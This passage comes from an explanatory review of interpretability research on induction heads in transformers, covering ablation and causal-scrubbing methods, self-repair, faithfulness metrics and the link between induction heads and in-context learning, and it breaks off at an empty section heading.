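Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, wrote a few months later that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the percentages. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but he thought the actual scores could belong either to explanations good enough for practical purposes or to ones too incomplete to be useful.

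The percentage recovered depends on which loss counts as 0%. Redwood also tested a small model that decides whether a string of brackets balances. The most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% when randomly shuffled answers set the zero point, and the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22. A rule that ignored the brackets and always gave the same probability would have a loss of 0.57. Measured against that rule, the recovery would be about −113%. The scrubbed model did so badly because it was still very confident when wrong. The induction study uses a more relevant zero point, the loss when the induction heads receive the wrong text. Its percentages therefore describe the share of those heads' contribution that survives, not the share of the whole model's performance.

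*Some common confusion about induction heads* (2023), an essay by a researcher who had spent six months at Redwood, argues that the textbook circuit is probably still the best short description. If the queries, keys and values were each limited to one route, the textbook routes would probably recover the most. The essay leaves open whether the circuit is mostly true with details missing or only a small part of what the heads do. The refinements to the matching step support the first reading, because they mostly added further sources of information about the same few tokens. Parroting suggests that the circuit is only a small part of what at least one head does.

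Neel Nanda welcomed the method but worried that it set too high a bar for what counts as a real circuit. Shlegeris, by contrast, wrote in a later review that he was glad the negative results had led Redwood to give up interpretability research within months. He doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toys, and recommended judging work on model internals by whether it helps with some practical task. He also thought that few people had adopted the method partly because it made people's explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the method had been of some use on very small models, where an explanation of how networks do modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

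## 2023 to 2026: how the choice of test changes the verdict

Causal scrubbing often takes too much compute to run in full, so most circuit studies remove a component or keep only the proposed circuit. The results of both tests need interpreting. For example, a small drop in performance after a removal may mean that the component does nothing, that another component does the same job, or that later layers compensated for the loss.

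### Two heads that can each supply the answer

Suppose that heads A and B both copy "lor" when "zib" appears again. Each adds 15 to the logit of "lor", and the other 49,999 tokens in the vocabulary have a logit of 0. In a second model, B is only a backup, which writes nothing while A is working but adds 14 when A is missing.

| Heads removed | Both always active: logit and probability of "lor" | B is a backup: logit and probability of "lor" |
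|---|---|---|
| None | 30, nearly 100% | 15, 98.5% |
| A | 15, 98.5% | 14, 96.0% |
| B | 15, 98.5% | 15, 98.5% |
| A and B | 0, 0.002% | 0, 0.002% |

In both models, removing one head lowers the probability by at most 2.5 percentage points, while removing both destroys the behaviour. The change in the logit after removing one head distinguishes the models. If both heads are always active, removing one halves the logit, but the probability falls only slightly because it was already close to its maximum. If one head is a backup, the logit barely changes either.

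*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* traces the problem to an assumption behind many tests, that removing a component has the same effect whether or not the others are present. If that is false, a head's importance depends on which other components are present, and researchers have to test heads in groups.

A small trained model behaves much like the additive case. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model on a labelling task. The model saw two handwritten characters with random labels, then saw one of them again and had to give its label. It reached 99.99% accuracy, and all eight heads in its second layer came to behave like induction heads to some degree.

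Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Singh and colleagues then switched off every second-layer head except one. The strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and several others also did well alone. The seven weaker heads together could also stand in for the strongest, so removing one head at a time could make the model seem hardly to need induction heads.

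The connections to the induction heads were redundant too. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each alone could bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Any one of the eight heads could learn the task when the team kept the other seven switched off throughout training. Learning was slower with only one, which may be why the full model uses several. Singh and colleagues warn against relying on removals alone, because removing a working part can make it look irrelevant.

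### Later layers make up for losses

The redundant heads in that model were already contributing before any removal. In larger models, later layers can also change their output in response to a removal, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they recorded how much every layer directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. Then they applied resample ablation to one attention layer and recorded the contributions again.

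After the removal, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Removing a component can seem to have little effect even when no other component has taken over its function, because the MLPs respond to the removal. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to the correct logit and a later MLP subtracts 4, for a net gain of 6. Without the attention layer, the MLP may subtract nothing, so the logit falls by 6 instead of 10.

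Dropout cannot be the only cause of self-repair, because the Chinchilla model showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout. Researchers who found backup heads in GPT-2 had suspected dropout because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so networks with spare parts perform better.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They defined the effect as:

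self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that no standard correction would work. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so removing the head improved its prediction.

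Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the rescaling of the residual stream just before the model computes its logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and what remains counts for more. A head can therefore seem to have a backup even when no heads or MLPs come after it. The type of ablation also matters. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it helped most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

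More recent work suggests that layers counteract each other even in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions in which neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite directions). The effect was absent early in training and grew as training went on. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the next layer's correction.

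If so, removing a layer also removes the correction it would have triggered, much as in the MLP example. But Patrawala and colleagues studied whole layers, not induction heads. The pattern was also missing from GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, so it can't explain all self-repair.

### Faithfulness as a ratio

Testing a whole circuit at once, by ablating everything outside it, avoids some of these problems. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, define the result as:

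faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) ÷ (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the full model's logit for "lor" is 5 higher than its logit for a wrong answer, and the circuit alone gives a difference of 3. When every component's output comes from a corrupted prompt, the logit for "lor" is 3 lower than the logit for the wrong answer, so the empty circuit's term is −3. The faithfulness is then (3 + 3) ÷ (5 + 3), or 0.75. Some studies leave out the empty-circuit baseline and divide 3 by 5, which gives the same circuit a score of 0.6.

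The ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models (2024)* reports 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model. The circuit that scored 3.48 is very good at the task but a poor copy of the model. It favours the answer much more strongly than the model does, probably because it leaves out parts that suppress the answer.

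### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then retested some published circuits with small changes to the procedure. The main example is a circuit in GPT-2 for indirect object identification, which completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". In the original test, keeping the circuit's heads and replacing the other heads' outputs with their averages recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

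| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ignore which token positions belong to the circuit | Lower |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |
| Average over more prompts when computing the mean | Higher |

The same circuit scored above 100% under some combinations and below 0% under others. Even with the method held fixed, scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent.

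What is being tested depends on whether the circuit is defined as a set of heads or a set of connections. If it consists of heads, each one can read anything the other heads in the circuit write. If it consists of connections, each head gets the real signal only along the listed routes and receives ablated values on the rest. Testing connections suits a claim about wiring, such as that an induction head's keys come from a previous-token head. It also cuts more routes that might work against the answer, which may be why it gave higher scores here.

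Miller and colleagues show that no single ablation method is always the right one, using a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler wrote from a known program. The program computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every text. The connection therefore looks unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces the positions with identical ones, but essential under zero ablation, which removes them.

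Earlier researchers treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when they tested three automatic search methods that rely on resample ablation. None of the three found that circuit perfectly. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the resample-ablation circuit instead, all three matched it perfectly.

The same issue arises for induction. A previous-token head needs information about token positions. A component that supplies this information would belong to the induction circuit under zero ablation, but might not under resample ablation with other texts of the same length. Either answer is reasonable, depending on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task.

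The ablation method can also change which of two circuits looks better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms? (2026)* compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from automatic searches, checking whether the more faithful circuit in each pair also performed better on new examples. On one set of tasks, with resample ablation, the more faithful circuit performed worse in 13 to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. On another set, zero ablation raised that share from 8.4% to 51.9% for one search method, which is no better than chance.

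### Testing a circuit against chance

A score of 0.75 doesn't say how good a circuit needs to be. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi and colleagues turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Preserved behaviour.** On a random example, the circuit alone should be about as likely to beat the full model as to lose to it. The test allows a winning rate between 40% and 60%.
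- **Localisation.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining parts should be statistically independent of the full model's performance. If the remaining parts still tend to do better where the full model does better, they hold some information about the task.
- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter. The test pads the circuit with random routes, measures the effect of removing a connection from the padding, and asks whether each original connection matters more than 90% of these.

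Of the six circuits tested, the two that came from compiled programs passed every test. Among the four that researchers had found in trained models, an induction circuit in a toy model did best, passing the tests of localisation and minimality but failing the test of preserved behaviour. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality, and the circuits for indirect objects and for comparing years passed none of the tests.

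The induction circuit's failure is consistent with Redwood's finding that the textbook wiring misses much of what induction heads use. However, the test counts wins and ignores their size, so a circuit that is very slightly worse on every example fails, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. The pass on localisation means only that the test found no remaining dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test would miss one.

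Shi and colleagues also ran less strict tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The induction circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 30% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. For the circuits that identify indirect objects and compare years, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement values came from a similar prompt, but not when they were zero. Shi and colleagues concluded that removal alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

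### Scoring the search methods

Faithfulness also depends on circuit size, because the complete model is a perfectly faithful circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore use each method to find circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. They then measure two areas on the plot. The area under the curve is larger when the circuits do the task well. The area between the curve and 1 is larger when the circuits depart from the full model's performance, even by doing the task better.

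Two invented methods, tested at only three sizes to keep the arithmetic short, show that the summaries can disagree:

| Method | Faithfulness with 0%, 50% and 100% of connections | Area under the curve (higher is better) | Distance from 1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1.4, 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| B | 0, 0.9, 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Method A is better at finding the parts that promote the right answer, while Method B is better at finding all the parts that affect it, including those that suppress it. Mueller and colleagues argue that both aims are legitimate but that earlier studies often confused them, for instance by searching for one kind of circuit and scoring the result as if it were the other.

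The benchmark covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, but not plain induction. The best methods either estimated each component's effect from gradients or learned which components to switch off. Entrants in a later competition based on the benchmark improved on these results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task (2025)*, combining several methods helped, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable.

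MIB makes methods comparable by fixing the tasks, the corrupted prompts and the formula. This doesn't show whether the chosen ablation is the right one, so the benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. Researchers can then count directly how many of that circuit's connections a method finds.

### Repeating the search on shuffled labels

Any search through hundreds of heads will find some with large effects, even if those effects are partly due to chance. Many studies compare the selected heads with random ones, but this doesn't fully correct for this selection bias because the random heads weren't chosen for large effects.

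In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (October 2026) looked for heads in Pythia-410M that react to how many Bs and Cs a prompt contains. Their search ranks all 384 heads, narrows them to 48 and then adds heads one at a time, up to 12. To check how well this search could do by chance, they took matched pairs of prompts, one with many Bs and one with few, and randomly swapped the labels "many" and "few" within each pair. They then reran the whole search, including the ranking.

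None of 99 such reruns did as well as the real search. The estimated chance of a result this good under random labelling is therefore (0 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1), or 0.01, the lowest value that 99 reruns can give.

The control worked for only one of the four ways of ordering the symbols, because the other three always produced the same pair of prompts and left nothing to shuffle. Li and colleagues also point out that a different set of heads might have done equally well. Their task is counting rather than induction, but the control would carry over. Researchers could pair texts that repeat a sequence with texts that don't, swap the labels at random and search for induction heads again.

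### Models built to have small circuits

Tests of a circuit are easier to interpret when the circuit is small and has few connections to the rest of the model. To produce such circuits, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models at OpenAI with most of the weights forced to be exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

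For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 or below when they froze everything outside it at its average over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

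One of them closely resembles the two-head induction circuit. It determines whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. An attention head first copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the set. When the name appears again, a later head uses that copy as a key to find the place and copy the type from it. The model then uses the type to predict the right way to add an item, instead of repeating a token.

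These circuits have passed mean ablation, but not full causal scrubbing. Mean ablation freezes the parts outside the circuit, which shows that the circuit can do the task without varying input from them. Unlike causal scrubbing, it doesn't test whether each part inside the circuit responds only to what its description says it does. The team checked its descriptions of individual parts by hand with activation patching, but only for three tasks, which it chose because they seemed simple.

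Another kind of evidence came from predicting the model's mistakes. The circuit for closing nested lists counts open brackets by averaging over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model did make these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about untried inputs is a useful addition to a faithfulness score because it doesn't depend on a choice of ablation.

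This approach can't replace the study of ordinary models. Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

### Can several circuits pass the same test?

Even if a circuit passes every test, many other circuits might pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this with networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to tell whether two bits differ. Many different parts of it could do the task perfectly on their own. Each of these circuits also had more than one consistent account of what its neurons computed.

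Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit didn't single out one explanation either. A network could do the task, for example, by checking that at least one bit is 1 and that the bits aren't both 1, or by checking for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1" separately. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and used activation patching to look for neurons that matched their intermediate steps, requiring the network to respond exactly as the algorithm would. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the same network.

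The result shows that a perfect score can't by itself rule out rival explanations, even when researchers have tried every input. But the networks studied are far simpler than a transformer and have no attention heads, so the result doesn't show how many rival explanations exist for a language model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting any explanation that predicts and controls the behaviour or requiring explanations to pass several different kinds of test.

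When more than one circuit can produce induction, whether this changes the explanation depends on how the circuits differ. In the model Singh and colleagues studied, the strongest head can do nearly all of the task alone, and so can the seven weaker heads together. Both sets work by matching and copying tokens, so they support the same account of how the model finds the answer. A circuit that matched positions instead of tokens would be a real rival, because it would fail on different inputs. But even when two sets work the same way, anyone who wants to switch the behaviour off has to remove both, since either can sustain most of it.

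## 2024 to 2026: does in-context learning depend on induction heads in larger models?

Olsson and colleagues removed heads only from small models, and they measured in-context learning as a fall in loss. Crosbie and Shutova tested whether larger models need induction heads for few-shot learning, the other common meaning of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They used Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which have 8 billion and 20 billion parameters.

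### Removing the top-scoring heads

Crosbie and Shutova ranked every head by its prefix-matching score and removed the top 1% or 3%, which was about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads and about 23 or 69 of InternLM's 2,304. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, because some layers may matter more than others regardless of what their heads do.

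They began with abstract patterns. In one task, the prompt showed sequences of letters, labelled "Foo" if they repeated a pair (X H X H) and "Bar" if they were random, and the model had to label a new sequence. In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". The labels were meaningless, so the models could learn the tasks only from the examples, and without examples both models performed at about chance.

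The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of these tasks:

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
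| InternLM, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

The largest drop from removing the top-scoring 1% of heads was 31.6 percentage points, for Llama on repeated letters, where removing random heads lowered performance by 5.4 points. With 3% removed, Llama performed at chance. InternLM's performance fell less, but in every row, removing its top-scoring heads still lowered performance more than removing random ones.

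In the word-pair tasks with two labels, the examples never shared a word with the new pair, so a model labelling "mango shark" would not have seen "mango monkey". A head that only matched identical words could not have found the right label. The heads were identified by their attention to exact repeats, but the models also relied on them in these tasks, which supports the 2022 suggestion that induction heads can match by similarity.

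Crosbie and Shutova then turned to seven ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or a sentence is subjective. A model can do some of these without examples, so they measured how much the examples helped:

benefit from examples = accuracy with ten examples − accuracy with none

Removing the top 1% of Llama's heads cut this benefit by 64% on the subjectivity task, compared with 12% for random removals. On film reviews, the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. These percentages can exaggerate the damage, because when the benefit is small, a small change in accuracy is a large percentage of it. But for detecting hate speech, removing Llama's top heads had no more effect than removing random ones. On one InternLM task, removing a random 3% of heads reduced the benefit more than removing the top 3%, partly because accuracy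 without examples had gone up.

### Blocking only the induction pattern

A head with a high prefix-matching score might matter because of something else it does. To check, Crosbie and Shutova used attention knockout, which leaves the heads in place but blocks part of their attention. They set selected attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights zero. In the word tasks, a token could no longer attend to tokens that had followed an earlier token of the same kind. After "grape shark: Foo", for instance, "fig" could not attend to "shark", which had followed another fruit, and a later colon could not attend to "Foo".

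In Llama, blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy on repeated letters to 65.3%, not far from the 59.7% after removing the heads. In InternLM, blocking lowered accuracy more than removal did. With 3% of heads affected, accuracy on the same task was 61.2% after blocking and 72.5% after removal.

Crosbie and Shutova concluded that the heads depend on the induction pattern. The InternLM result may also have arisen because the attention weights in each row must still add up to 1, so a blocked head has to attend elsewhere and may write misleading information, whereas a removed head writes a harmless average.

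The experiment gives good evidence that these heads work by reading the blocked tokens, but weaker evidence that they work by matching. Every label in the prompt follows a colon, so at the final colon the block hides all the labels, right and wrong. This would disrupt any head that collects labels from the examples, even if it never compared the new item with the old ones. Blocking only the labels of matching examples would separate the two explanations.

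### Heads that carry a summary of the task

Many few-shot tasks can't be solved by copying. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Studies from 2023 and 2024, led by Roee Hendel and Eric Todd, found that some heads produce a compact summary of the task, in this case something like "give the capital". Adding this summary, called a function vector, to the model's computation on another prompt can make the model do the task even when that prompt has no useful examples.

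Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that write function vectors with induction heads. They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. To find function vector heads, they followed a procedure from Todd's team:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output.
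2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Greece might be paired with Beijing. The prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1.
4. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. The average rise over many tasks is the head's function vector score.

This is a form of activation patching, and it tests whether a head's output is enough to partly restore the task.

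Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But the scores were related, since in most models the typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high on function vector score.

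### How the overlap changes the result

Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the heads with the highest induction scores lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing the top function vector heads. The direction of this effect agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. They then repeated the removals, but when removing heads by induction score they spared any in the top 2% by function vector score, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy severely.

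To see what the exclusion does, suppose a model has five induction heads, one of which is also a function vector head, and removing all five lowers accuracy from 80% to 60%. If removing only the other four lowers it to 78%, most of the apparent importance of induction heads depends on the shared head.

Neither the example nor the real experiments show which of the shared head's two roles matters. Sparing the shared heads measures what the remaining induction heads contribute, so it leaves out any induction that the shared heads perform. The result is strong evidence against the view that induction heads in general drive few-shot learning in these models, but weaker evidence that induction itself contributes nothing.

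The comparison also somewhat favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for improving answers on few-shot tasks and then measured how removing heads affected answers on few-shot tasks. They used different tasks for the two steps, which prevents the most direct circularity, but the tasks were of a similar kind. They selected induction heads by their attention to random tokens, so those heads could have turned out to have no connection with few-shot tasks.

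The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the right answer is always a label that can appear in the examples, so a head can help by finding that label and copying it. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require an answer that isn't in the examples. Crosbie and Shutova also didn't check whether their top heads had high function vector scores. They removed only about ten heads from Llama, so not many of those can have had high scores, but one or two might have been enough to affect the results.

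In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. The gap widened as models grew, so conclusions from small models may not hold for large ones.

### Few-shot accuracy and falling loss

Yin and Steinhardt also measured how removals affected the 2022 in-context learning score, which is the difference between the loss at token 50 and at token 500. In models with at least 345 million parameters, the order was reversed, and removing induction heads lowered this score more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models got larger. Much of the conflict with the 2022 results therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

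Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. In each, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads lowered the in-context learning score more. One was an ordinary model with 36 layers. Another began training with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers from its middle. The third had 28 distinct layers and ran eight of them twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

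When Kapl and colleagues removed a large share of induction heads, performance on both measures dropped more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. How much a model relies on these heads therefore depends partly on how its layers were created, even when its training data and final depth are the same.

The grown model also ended with stronger induction heads than the ordinary model. Ten of its top twelve came from two heads in the original four-layer network, which the growth process had copied along with their layers. But the looped model relied more on its induction heads than the ordinary model did, even though the two ended with similar prefix-matching scores, so those scores would not have revealed the difference.

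### Training a model not to copy

Yin and Steinhardt tracked individual heads during the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later declined. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction may be a step toward the more complex function vector mechanism. If so, preventing induction heads from forming should also hold back few-shot learning.

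*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes an experiment that comes close to this. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters in which a token didn't count towards the loss if it completed a pair that had already appeared in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. After 5,000 training steps, the new model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control that excluded the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the drop in copying came from which tokens were excluded, not from how many. During training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with only one in the new model.

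The two models then did 34 tasks that require more than copying text, such as naming capitals. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the one trained not to copy. In some tasks with few possible answers, the right answer appeared among the examples. When the researchers prevented this, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 15.1% and the other model's rose to 22.1%. Some of the ordinary model's correct answers had evidently come from copying, and copying probably lowered its accuracy when the examples contained only wrong answers.

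Function vector heads still developed in the new model and still mattered for these tasks, as did concept induction heads, which copy whole words instead of single tokens. A model can therefore develop this kind of few-shot learning without a sharp rise in induction, at least at this size. Induction could still play a smaller role, since some prefix matching survived. The main comparison used one training run per model, though two further runs under slightly different conditions showed similar trends.

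The in-context learning score, by contrast, jumped early in training in the ordinary model and got worse over time in the one trained not to copy. When the researchers calculated the score only from tokens that copying couldn't predict, the jump disappeared and the models didn't differ significantly. The standard score therefore mostly measures literal copying.

This helps to explain evidence that seems to point the other way. When Chen and colleagues added or removed the training examples that most influenced induction heads, the in-context learning scores of small Pythia models rose or fell with the heads' prefix-matching scores. They describe this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. But they again measured in-context learning as a fall in loss, and their largest model had 160 million parameters. The influential examples also contained a lot of repetitive text,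 such as LaTeX and XML code, so they may have taught the models to use repetition in other ways too. Chen and colleagues accept that such a hidden common cause is possible.

### Do higher scores go with better copying?

Removing heads doesn't show whether a model with more or stronger induction heads would do better. *Reading Without a Reader* looks for such a relationship by comparing eight small open models. It correlates each model's highest prefix-matching score with its gain from context on a synthetic copying task. Models with higher scores tended to gain more, but the rank correlation of 0.57 (p = 0.139) could easily have arisen by chance.

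The result is inconclusive and shouldn't count as evidence that the score is irrelevant. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, while 0.57 would have been significant with 13 models. The top scores also ranged only from 0.87 to 0.98. If every model has a head that matches almost perfectly, small differences between the best heads can't explain much. Several of the models came from the same family, so they weren't independent cases.

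We can also infer little from the highest score about how induction is divided among heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of a model's gain on repeated random tokens, depending on the model. The effects were smallest in the two larger GPT-2 models, where other heads presumably compensated.

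### Adding copying practice to training

A more direct test of the relationship is to try to strengthen induction while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Sabry and Belz (2025) did this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using a method called Bi-Induct. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on a large collection of natural text, mixed with short synthetic snippets for practising copying. Each snippet contained 20 random tokens, a space, and then the same tokens again. The probability of inserting a snippet before a natural passage fell steadily from 50% at the start of training to zero by the end.

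Besides this forward version, they trained one with snippets that repeated the tokens in reverse order, one with both kinds of snippet, and one with natural text alone. At each model size, all four versions trained for the same number of steps on sequences of the same length, so they used equal computation. In the three versions with snippets, the snippets replaced some of the natural text.

Sabry and Belz report that the snippets reliably increased induction activity, but their detailed measurements support this better for the two smaller model sizes. At those sizes, induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the models trained with snippets than in the models trained on natural text, and slightly more heads had positive scores. At 1 billion parameters, however, the natural-text model had the earliest clear peaks, and 12 of its selected heads had positive scores, compared with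 6 in the forward version. Training on reverse copying had almost no effect on the heads meant to do it, whose scores never rose above about 0.04.

Few-shot results on 14 standard benchmarks were flat:

| Parameters | Natural text only | Best version with snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 22.7 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 billion | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| 1 billion | 24.2 | 24.3 |

A modest improvement would hardly have shown up on these benchmarks, since even a nearly eightfold increase in model size raised the average score by only 1.5 points. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the versions performed about equally at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly the best at 1 billion parameters.

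To see how much each model depended on its induction heads, Sabry and Belz removed the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one. In models this small, that means one head per layer. They compared the effect on the simpler tasks with removing an equal number of random heads. The table shows the change in the average score as a percentage of the intact model's score, with the effect of random removals in brackets:

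| Training | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| With forward copying | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With reverse copying | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With both | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

At every size, removing the top heads did the most damage to the model trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz concluded that natural text produces a small set of induction heads that the model depends on, while copying practice leads the model to use more heads, which can replace one another. They note that a mechanism can be easy to detect without being "load-bearing", meaning that the model may not depend on it.

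The control weakens this conclusion for the middle size. If we count only the damage beyond that from random removals, the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on natural text lost 10.4%, less than the 14.1% lost by the forward version. The natural-text models still lost the most at the other two sizes, by a wide margin at 0.13 billion and a narrow one at 1 billion (15.5% versus 13.6% for reverse copying). Random removals improved the smallest natural-text model by 17%, so these scores are noisy.

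Another problem is that the test selected one head from every layer, but many layers have no induction head. In the smallest natural-text model, only 3 of the 12 selected heads had a positive score. The test therefore removed other heads along with induction heads, in proportions that varied between the versions.

Copying practice also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Sabry and Belz measured this by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. At 0.13 billion parameters, perplexity was 21.8 with natural text alone and 25.8 with forward snippets. At 1 billion, it was 14.1 and 14.9, so the gap narrowed with model size. Because every model had the same budget, we can't tell from this experiment whether extra induction was useless or whether it helped a little and the loss of natural text cancelled the benefit. The experiment does show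 that strengthening induction this way is less useful than training on the natural text it replaces.

The snippets may have been too artificial. Training on repeated random tokens encourages exact copying, but to predict natural text a model also has to learn when copying is appropriate. The natural text also already contained plenty of repetition, so the models may have had little to gain from adding more.

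### Giving a model a separate way to copy

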